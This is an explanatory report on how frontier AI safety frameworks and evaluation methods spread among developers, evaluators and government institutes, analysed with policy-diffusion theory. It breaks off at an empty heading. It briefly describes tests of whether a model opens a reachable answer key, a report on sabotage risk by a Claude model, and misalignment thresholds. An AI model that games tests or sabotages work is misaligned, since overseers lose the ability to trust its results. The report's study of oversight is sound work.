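# How AI evaluation and audit standards spread among AI companies, governments and standards bodies

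## Evaluations, audits, standards and the ways they spread

AI evaluation and audit standards are the written rules and shared methods that organisations use to test AI models and check the companies that build them. In the early 2020s, a handful of developers and small research groups wrote most of them, largely for their own use. Versions now appear in company policies, government guidance, International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards, European and American law, and the declarations that governments sign at summits. Political scientists and sociologists have long studied how policies spread in other fields, from smoking bans to corporate tax, and have developed ways to tell why one organisation adopts another's rules or practices. These methods also apply to AI, with some adjustment because companies do much of the adopting.

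### Tests, audits and certificates

An evaluation is one or more tests that measure what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards keep it from doing something. To find out what a model can do, a tester might give it access to a practice computer network with planted weaknesses and count how many it exploits. To measure a tendency, the tester might leave the answer key to a task within the model's reach and record how often the model opens it. To test safeguards, the tester tries every available method to get help that the model should refuse to give. The result applies only to the version of the model tested, with the tools and time the tester allowed. A better prompt or a bigger budget can raise the score, so a low score may understate what the model can do.

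In an audit, an outside party uses non-public evidence to check a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. Suppose a developer's published frontier safety framework, a policy that ties tests for dangerous capabilities to promised safeguards, requires new tests before every release. An auditor would ask for the test logs and internal release decisions, interview staff, and compare the dates. A journalist working from the published policy lacks this evidence, and the company's own compliance team is not an outside party, so neither performs an audit in this sense. Auditors also differ in how much certainty they claim for their findings, and their profession grades that certainty in assurance levels.

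A certificate is a certification body's formal statement, usually valid for a fixed period, that an organisation or product meets a written standard. Companies can, for instance, be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A buyer learns from this certificate that auditors found the required procedures in place, such as assigned responsibilities and risk assessments, but learns almost nothing about how a given model behaves under attack. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate and still sell a model that does badly in an evaluation.

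### Formal standards, laws and common practice

A standard here means a written rule or method that several organisations use, whether or not a formal body issued it. The consequences of ignoring a standard depend on where it comes from.

Standards bodies such as ISO, its sister organisation the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the European pair CEN-CENELEC work through committees, which draft a text, collect comments and put it to a vote. This can take years. The resulting standard is not binding by itself, though a contract or a law may later refer to it. A legislature can write a rule directly into law, with a regulator to enforce it and penalties for breach. Some practices become common without a committee or a statute. For example, large AI developers routinely published a "system card", a report on a model's tests and known risks, alongside major releases before any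 law required it.

These categories overlap. A harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request, gives companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance, so a voluntary text has much of the effect of a law. Informal practice can also become more binding. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a founding paper in the sociology of organisations, lists forces besides legislation that hold organisational rules in place: public opinion, social prestige, knowledge certified by the education system, and the courts' definitions of negligence. The last of these matters for AI because a developer that skips a test all its rivals run may have to justify the omission in court, even if no statute mentions the test.

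### The actors

Developers have the model and decide who else may see it. They can test earlier and more deeply than anyone else, and they can adopt a policy, and usually withdraw it, without asking permission. Third-party evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, build tests and run them on other organisations' models, but they need the developer's cooperation to test anything beyond the public version. AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models on behalf of governments. They can draw on classified knowledge that private evaluators lack, about weapons for example, but much of their access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the companies rather than legal powers.

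Standards bodies can give a text formal standing but cannot make anyone follow it. Regulators can demand documents and impose fines within the powers the legislature gave them, but few have the staff to run difficult evaluations themselves. Buyers and insurers can influence developers through contracts. A bank can refuse to buy from a developer without a certificate, and an insurer can charge that developer more. Neither is likely to read a long technical report, so a document with a yes-or-no answer appeals to both. An organization can also spread a standard without adopting it, as when an evaluator uses the same method with several developers.

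### Copying and its look-alikes

Diffusion is the process by which one organisation's adoption of a rule makes others more likely to adopt it. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) give the standard account of diffusion among governments in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*. They wanted to explain why so many countries opened their markets and held free elections at about the same time. Between 1980 and 2000 the proportion of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 percent to almost 60 percent. The spread of democracy, privatisation and open capital markets followed the S-shaped curve that diffusion researchers expect, with a few early adopters, then a rush, then a levelling off.

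An S-curve does not prove that governments copied one another. The political economists Jeffry Frieden and Ronald Rogowski had offered a simpler explanation for economic opening, that cheaper transport and communication made a closed economy more costly for every government at once. Each government could then have opened its economy independently. Simmons and colleagues accept that such shocks matter, and they treat independent choice as the null hypothesis, so anyone who claims diffusion has to show that domestic conditions alone cannot predict when a government adopts.

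The same caution applies to the texts of AI policies. When a new generation of models turns out to be good at finding software flaws, several developers may add a hacking test within months of one another simply because each saw this in its own results. The political scientist Gilardi (2016) separates convergence, the degree to which policies grow more alike, from diffusion, and treats convergence as a useful complement to the study of diffusion or a reason to start looking for it. A related confusion arose in organisational research. According to Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, many researchers came to treat similarity among organisations ("isomorphism") as a cause of diffusion, although the original theory treated it as a result.

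One way to separate influence from common causes is to measure those causes and control for them. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, did this for smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They controlled for each city's population, income, schooling and share of health workers, among other things, to distinguish neighbours that influenced each other from neighbours that were merely alike. There are only a dozen or so leading AI developers, too few for this method. The evidence about them has to come from documents, dates and testimony, such as an adopter's citation of the earlier text, a consultant who worked on both, or an arbitrary detail (an odd threshold, a repeated mistake) that two teams would be unlikely to produce independently. Even a copied paragraph proves only that the adopter had access to the wording. A company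 may copy a rival's policy because a regulator has demanded one at short notice, in which case the demand explains the adoption, not the rival's example.

### Four mechanisms

Simmons and colleagues distinguish coercion, competition, learning and emulation, and Shipan and Volden test the same four under nearly the same names.

Coercion means adopting a rule because someone with power over the adopter requires it or makes refusal disadvantageous. The power may come from force, money, or a monopoly on expertise. Coercion can also work without threats, as when a large country changes its own rules and smaller ones would be worse off keeping theirs. Showing coercion requires identifying who did the coercing, establishing that this party wanted the policy, and tracing the channel of influence. For example, if the International Monetary Fund (IMF) coerced countries into a reform, it should have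 favoured that reform, and the countries that adopted it should be the ones that most needed IMF loans. Even this evidence can mislead. Simmons and colleagues cite the political scientist James Vreeland, who argues that governments often take IMF loans because they want someone else to impose the conditions. It is similarly hard to tell whether a law coerces an AI developer that lobbied for it.

Pressure from above can also reduce adoption. In Shipan and Volden's data, a state smoking law lowered by 26 percent the odds that a city in that state would pass its own, and a state law that expressly barred local rules lowered them by 94 percent. Some scholars separate coercion from the other mechanisms on theoretical grounds. *Policy Diffusion*, a later paper in the same tradition, describes it as the only mechanism in which the powerful enforce adoption, while in the others governments react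 to each other's decisions. Gilardi's own list has only the other three. For AI, a list that includes coercion is more useful, since laws and government demands are part of what needs explaining.

Under competition, an organisation adopts a rule to compete with its rivals for customers, investment or freedom to operate. The rule doesn't have to work, as long as investors or buyers believe in it. Simmons and colleagues consider general exposure to the market poor evidence of this process. They ask for a map of who competes with whom, and for signs that a change by one member of that network makes a change by the others more likely, especially by its closest rivals. Research on investment treaties in the same journal issue met that test, finding that developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so. Among AI developers,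 comparable evidence would be a firm seeking a certificate soon after its closest rival starts to advertise one, while firms in other markets do not seek one.

Competition can also slow the spread of a rule. Cities feared that smoking restrictions would drive smokers to take their business to the next town. A city's odds of adopting a given restriction were 14 percent lower if it had three neighbours of its own size without that restriction than if it had no neighbours close by. A developer that delays a release for testing while its rivals do not may similarly worry about losing customers.

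When a rule spreads by learning, organisations adopt it because others' experience suggests that it works. They start with a belief about what is effective, see results elsewhere, and revise the belief. Measurable success should therefore come before adoption. If privatisation spread by learning, for example, higher growth and lower deficits in countries that had privatised should predict which countries would privatise next. Learners can still reach the wrong conclusion if they weigh the evidence unevenly. Simmons and colleagues describe research on public employment cuts in rich countries, where governments acted on evidence that the cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that a larger public sector helped it.

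Learning will be hard to establish as a reason AI testing spreads, because success is hard to see. If a model causes no disaster, good tests may have prevented one, or the model may never have been dangerous. Shipan and Volden had a milder version of this problem in their study of city smoking laws. They could not measure how well each law worked, so they measured "opportunity to learn" instead, as the share of a state's population already living under such a law. When they examined learning alone, a rise of ten percentage points in that share was associated with a 49 percent increase in a city's odds of adopting a law. They justified this measure on the grounds that cities hardly ever repealed these laws and that health research had found them effective. Few AI testing rules have a comparable record, so the number of earlier adopters is much weaker evidence of learning there.

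Emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, means adopting a rule because respected peers have it, regardless of the evidence that it works. They distinguish it from learning by whether the adopter focuses on the action or on whoever took it. A child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone touch it is learning from the action, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating the brother. To detect emulation, Simmons and colleagues suggest testing whether shared culture and membership of professional communities and advocacy groups still predict adoption after accounting for the other three mechanisms.

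When Shipan and Volden modelled imitation alone, a city was three times as likely to adopt a smoking rule if the nearest bigger city already had it. With all four mechanisms in the model, the estimated effect of imitation fell by more than half, mainly because much of the apparent imitation had been learning. Imitation also faded faster. Two years on, its estimated effect had dropped by nearly half, while those of learning and competition had dropped by less than a quarter. So a burst of near-identical policies within weeks of a prestigious company's announcement looks like imitation, and slow adoption after published results looks more like learning. Simmons and colleagues admit that the two can still be hard to tell apart, because organisations with little time learn mostly from the peers they already watch.

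### Three pressures on organisations

These mechanisms come from research on governments. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) gives an older account that applies to companies. It sets aside market competition and names three other pressures that make organisations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to model themselves on others in their field that seem more legitimate or successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions.

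Coercive pressure closely matches coercion, and the same evidence would reveal it. Mimetic pressure is a form of emulation. If it is at work, the least certain organisations should copy the most, and they should copy whoever looks successful. Normative pressure, which the theory of governments only touches on, should spread practices as people change employers. For example, safety staff who trained in the same few places would bring their idea of proper testing to their new jobs. This could be happening in AI, because the field is small and its specialists often move between companies, evaluators and government institutes. Companies could then end up with similar policies because they hire similar people, even if none of them pays attention to the others.

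### Adoption on paper and in practice

An organisation that adopts a standard may not change what it does. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations take on many rules because the rules make them look proper and modern, and that such rules often fit badly with the daily work. To keep both, the organisation separates its formal structure from what its people do, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In the case of a standard, this means adopting it on paper while practice stays much the same. Goals become vague (hospitals, in their example, "treat, not cure, patients"), managers avoid checking closely, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Accreditors, boards and government agencies go along with this because they often take credentials at face value.

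Decoupling can happen in good faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that people inside decoupled organisations often work hard to make things work, and Simmons and colleagues report that many poorer countries ratified treaties on welfare rights without the means to carry them out. Spending rose after ratification only in developed countries. A small AI developer that signs up to tests it cannot afford would be in a similar position to the poorer countries.

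A four-step scale keeps paper and practice apart:

| Step | What the organisation has done | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public statement | Endorsed the standard in general terms | A signature, speech or press release |
| 2. Written policy | Turned it into rules for its own staff | A document that names the tests, the thresholds and who decides |
| 3. Actual practice | Followed the rules when they applied | Dated test results for particular models, release decisions, staff accounts |
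| 4. Outside check | Let an independent party compare practice with policy | A report by someone who saw non-public evidence |

An imaginary developer might adopt one standard, testing a model for its usefulness to hackers before release, as follows. Its chief executive signs a declaration at a summit supporting such tests, which is the first step and commits the company to little. Six months later, the company takes the second step by publishing a policy that names the tests, sets a score above which extra safeguards apply, and requires an officer to approve each major release. Over the following year it releases four models. It publishes results dated before the release for three of them, but calls the fourth an "update" and publishes no results. The company's practice is therefore partial, and so far all the evidence for it comes from the company itself.

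The developer then lets an evaluator see its logs. The evaluator reruns some of the tests and confirms two of the three sets of results, but finds that in the third set the model had a fraction of the time that the policy prescribes. The developer has now reached the fourth step, but its record on the third step looks worse than before. If it had hired the same evaluator only to confirm that it had a policy and an officer in post, it could still have truthfully announced an outside check, and nobody would have learned that the model had too little time.

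The steps also need not come in order. Some developers tested models for years before they wrote a policy, and an outside body can certify a developer's procedures without examining the tests themselves. Reaching the fourth step does not mean that the standard is good. The imaginary developer could follow its policy exactly, with an honest auditor checking, and still use tests that miss the attacks hackers actually use.

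## How one company's safety policy was taken up by other developers

The evaluator METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first to try it, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it published on 19 September of that year. Twelve developers had a framework by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. Companies publish these documents with dates and version numbers, so outsiders can see who wrote what first, which is seldom possible with internal rules.

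### The original commitment

Anthropic wanted rules for dangers that its models did not yet pose, so it chose if-then commitments. If tests showed that a model had reached a certain capability, such as enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a weapon, the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. ASL-3 includes measures against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without the developer's controls.

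Anthropic wrote in its original policy that if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The pause became the best-known part of the policy, and Anthropic removed it in 2026.

In an October 2024 entry in its safety policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the policy to be an example that other companies could draw on. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had originally hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would introduce similar policies and these would become voluntary industry standards or inform new laws.

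### From three developers to twelve

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic claims some credit for both, which it says appeared within a few months of its own policy. The dates are consistent with this claim, since the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists all three as detailed policies that predate the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, held eight months after Anthropic published its first version. But Anthropic benefits from claiming credit, and laboratories with similar models could have arrived at similar rules from their own test results.

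At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising governments that they would publish such a framework. Four more signed later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs, and most of the others were slow to follow. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. Besides the first three, these were Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI, the South Korean internet company Naver and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates.

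Eight signatories are missing from that list. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six as having published nothing: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So twelve of the twenty had kept the promise about a year and a half after the summit. The count was the same in March 2026, when *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, listed Anthropic and eleven others. California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice now ask large developers for frameworks, so a company that publishes its first one may be doing so for legal reasons.

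The Seoul promise probably explains much of the rush to publish frameworks in 2025. All twelve publishers had signed it, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers, had neither signed nor published. This is weak evidence, though, because companies that already intended to write a framework had the least reason not to sign. The promise was also not strongly coercive, since it gave governments no way to punish the six signatories that published nothing.

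The wording of Naver's framework is better evidence of copying. Naver commits to testing its systems for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if their performance has grown sixfold. Anthropic's first policy also set a three-month test interval, and it included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for growth between tests. Naver uses the sixfold figure as a trigger for testing rather than as a margin, but two teams working separately are unlikely to have chosen both numbers. Anthropic has since dropped the three-month interval.

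Some outsiders also helped, or offered to help, more than one developer write its policy. METR has written example frameworks, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, and offers to help any developer write its own, according to its *Published company policies*. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, contributed to G42's framework. This is close to the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, in which specialists carry a practice from one organisation to the next.

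### What the followers copied

METR records which of nine elements each company's framework contains. All twelve companies describe safeguards on the deployed model, some form of accountability, and a plan to update the policy. Eleven promise to secure the model's weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine commit to a timetable for tests, and nine state conditions for stopping a release. Eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, for instance by giving it tools and removing its tendency to refuse.

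The least demanding elements therefore spread furthest. Any company can promise to update its policy, but a halt could mean losing a product, and thorough testing takes staff and computing power that a smaller developer may lack. Even these counts are generous, because METR checks whether an element is present, not how demanding it is. For example, METR counts Cohere as having the "accountability" element because its chief executive delegates the final decision on safety to the chief scientist.

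Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Several describe the biological threshold by the kind of person the model could help. For Anthropic and OpenAI, this is someone with a basic technical background, and for G42 it is someone with only introductory biology experience. Cohere instead concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. It rejects thresholds for autonomous or self-replicating AI because it considers research on those risks still immature. Cohere sells software to businesses and may have good reasons for this choice, but as a result, frameworks with similar titles can deal with almost entirely different harms.

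### Three frameworks side by side

The first three adopters still have the most detailed policies among the large developers. The table compares the versions in METR's latest edition, but Anthropic has since replaced its version.

| Element | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research; cyber capabilities under assessment | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
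| When to test in depth | When a model has four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or after six months of improvements in technique | Every frontier model due for external release, plus internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | First external release of a new model, then any version with meaningful new capabilities |
| How hard to test | Without safety training that could hide abilities, with basic fine-tuning | With a version that hardly ever refuses and the best available tools; the result counts as a lower bound | The company will "seek to equip" the model with suitable tools |
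| Safeguards | ASL-3 standards for deployment and security | Before release at High; during development as well at Critical | A written safety case before release; a recommended security level for each threshold |
| Halting development | Pause training of equally capable models until ASL-3 security is in place | Halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Examples of when risk is acceptable for further development |
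| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Outside check | Review of procedures by a third party about once a year | Third-party tests if the company thinks they are warranted and good testers are available | The company aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |

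All three companies use the same sequence of testing, threshold and safeguard, but they differ in what triggers it. Anthropic's rule depends on measured growth, so a model that improves gradually could go up to six months without a full assessment. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, but it tests internal systems only if they are agents that advance the frontier.

METR counts both companies' rules as conditions for halting development, but the rules also differ in how easily outsiders could check them. Anthropic's version 2.2 names the missing safeguard and the models affected, so an observer could in principle check whether the company had paused. Google DeepMind lists examples of circumstances in which it would find the risk acceptable, and the examples end in judgements such as an "appropriate level proportionate to the risk", so an outsider would find it far harder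 to show that the company had broken its rule.

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI make the decisions under their companies' safety policies, though OpenAI's board can overrule its executives. Google DeepMind's framework does not name the body that decides. OpenAI's leadership can accept any remaining risk after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's annual outside review covers whether staff followed the procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

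### Grading the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, rather than only recording whether each element was present. The team at SaferAI took the criteria from a model of risk management that draws on aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

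Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, G42 at 24, Meta at 21 and Google DeepMind at 20. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, three times the median, which is the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion.

The absolute scores deserve less weight than the comparison. The criteria describe what older industries built over decades, and the paper calls them aspirational. It also uses weights of its own choosing, and other assessments rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which assessed more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework that came third.

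The peer ceiling is the more useful figure for studying diffusion. If developers had been learning from one another, the best provisions should have spread, and mostly they haven't. The gap is largest in governance, where the ceiling is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI developers didn't need to invent these roles. Yet eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Later developers adopted the outline of the first policy but left out much of what would let someone inside the company say no. That looks more like emulation than learning, though a developer far from the frontier may also have judged that it didn't need all of these provisions yet.

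Developers with less advanced models, outside the five that Stelling and colleagues class as the frontier, got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 scored 90 percent for its promise of annual external audits, and NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, with regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies whose models are far from any threshold can promise more because they are less likely to have to keep those promises.

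### Paper and practice

The grades apply only to written policies, so they cannot show decoupling directly. A company would score well for a strong policy that nobody followed, and badly for a thin one even if its staff were careful.

The study does show that decoupling would be hard to detect. Most companies word their promises to pause as discretionary, so a company that says it "may" pause keeps its promise whether or not it pauses. Such wording resembles the vague goals that Meyer and Rowan described. No company scored 25 percent or higher on defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could verify. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better for developing a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

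The evidence on whether these policies change companies' conduct is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time, including automatic filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened protections on new models that year after their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues, who rely on the companies' own reports. At these three companies, the earliest adopters, test results led to stronger protections in this one domain.

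The evidence from xAI points the other way. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a report similar to a system card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, replaced these thresholds with limits on how the model behaves, such as answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds.

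A company can also close a gap between its rules and its practice by changing the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between rounds of testing to six months, arguing that rushing had made the tests worse. The argument is reasonable, and few companies publish their shortfalls. But Anthropic extended a deadline it had missed, and no outsider had a say in the decision.

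### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's first policy said the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, broadened this exception. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

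Other developers' policies contain similar terms. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had no provision about competitors, but under version 3.0 the company can justify a release on the ground that it adds little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. Security can also count as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. For its highest threshold in AI research, Google DeepMind recommends a demanding security level but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Meta's policy has a similar effect because its critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, so a model that does what a rival's model already does would not meet it.

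The dates are consistent with copying, but each developer could also have written its clause independently out of the same competitive worry. Either way, if one developer drops a safeguard, the others can cite the lower standard to justify their own decisions, and the standard can fall step by step without any company breaking its policy. Stelling and colleagues report that researchers have raised this concern, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replied that a fixed threshold could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

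OpenAI measures biological risk against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release cannot raise the threshold at which OpenAI's own models count as dangerous. But OpenAI's leadership still decides how much of the measured risk to accept.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. Earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that the new version drops this language and the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, chiefly keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends to the whole industry. It now only recommends protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers, which it previously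 required for later models.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy set strict future safeguards, which the company reserved the right to weaken if other developers did not match them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from a lower level and will go higher if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any rival with demonstrably better safeguards, provided the costs are comparable.

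In exchange, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists nonbinding public goals on which the company will grade itself. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explain why the company went ahead with them.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to put some of the strictest safeguards in place, since the research institute RAND considers its highest security level currently out of reach. In the policy, Anthropic also argues that a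 developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund mention the further argument that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Under its old policy, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned AI to an acceptable level if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The difficulty of assessing Opus 4.6 supports Anthropic's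 complaint about ambiguity, but the company also withdrew a requirement shortly before it might have applied. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised separately.

Critics and defenders disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever made a binding promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had said it might do so if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company could not back out. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself in this way, and had urged him to hold it to that. The policy's written clause on revisions supports Karnofsky,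 but the critic's testimony, if accurate, suggests that people relied on a stronger promise than the document contained, and that staff encouraged them to.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he credited it for admitting this openly instead of rewriting the policy just before a release. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they argue that if it had kept the pledge and then used its exception, it would have had an incentive to understate the risk that its models added.

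Their remaining objections are harder to answer. A pause would have shown governments that a leading developer took the danger seriously, and a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release will not have the same effect. If the obstacle is collective action, by its own logic Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation than it has. It could also have made commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as guaranteeing a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. Because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, others may now treat version 3.0 as permission to drop their own promises to pause without adopting the new reports.

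Williams and Freund also complained that Anthropic would be assessing its own work, since version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. In version 3.2, in April 2026, Anthropic went a small way toward addressing this by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, the power to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers.

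## Shared testing methods among government AI institutes

Testing methods have spread among governments mostly through technical staff, who share software, test the same models and write papers together, whereas frontier safety frameworks spread between companies mainly as published documents. By July 2026 the institutes of nine countries and the European Union had completed a first common guide to running evaluations. Heads of government called for common standards in two declarations that autumn. The United States and the United Kingdom, whose institutes supplied much of the guide, appear to have signed neither.

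### Inspect and the network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a free, open-source software package for testing AI models. Every evaluation involves sending questions to a model, handling errors, grading the answers and keeping a log, and Inspect provides shared code for these tasks. If every team writes its own code instead, a bug or odd design choice in one team's code can change its scores. Inspect also includes many public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method).

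Testing software can spread a method between countries without any agreement between governments. A tester in Nairobi who installs Inspect and keeps its default settings follows choices that British staff made, perhaps without knowing it. Singapore has its own package, Moonshot, and the network of institutes suggests either one, so two evaluators can follow the same advice and run different code.

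That network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The new name leaves out safety. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is may find it easier to cooperate on measurement.

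### Why the same test can give different scores

Members of the network have also run joint tests, in which several institutes put the same questions to the same model and compare the results. In the first, in 2024, they tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, so they did not need Meta's permission.

When institutes get different scores in such an exercise, the difference may come from how they tested rather than from the model. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists many choices that can affect a result, including how to combine repeated attempts at the same question. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt, and gets five attempts at each. Institutes scoring the same answers could correctly report about 30 percent by averaging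 all attempts, about 83 percent by counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, or about 16 percent by requiring a majority of correct attempts.

Results can also depend on who hosts the model. Providers may set different limits on text length for the same model, or serve a compressed version that is cheaper to run but less capable. According to the network, evaluators who host a model themselves are particularly at risk of serving a degraded version. Open-weight models therefore solve the problem of permission but make it harder to be sure that everyone is testing the same thing. The network advises evaluators to compare early results with scores published by developers and others, and to investigate large gaps.

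### Choosing what to measure

The guide covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. It is meant for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, who are likely to start with this kind of test.

An evaluator should first decide why it is testing, because comparing two products calls for a different test than judging how much a model would help hackers. It then defines the "measurement construct", the exact ability it wants to measure, and notes what the definition excludes. It also has to justify using the test to measure that ability. A multiple-choice chemistry quiz, for example, may measure skill at ruling out wrong options as much as knowledge of chemistry.

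Most evaluators will then survey the public benchmarks and read some of the questions by hand. They should avoid tests that have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models, and ask whether a model could have seen the questions during training. A human score for comparison also helps, because without one it is hard to say whether 10 percent is good or bad.

The network warns that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they tend to pick abilities that a machine can score easily, which may not be the ones they care about. It therefore asks them to treat automation as a separate decision and to check the machine's grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

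### Fixing the protocol

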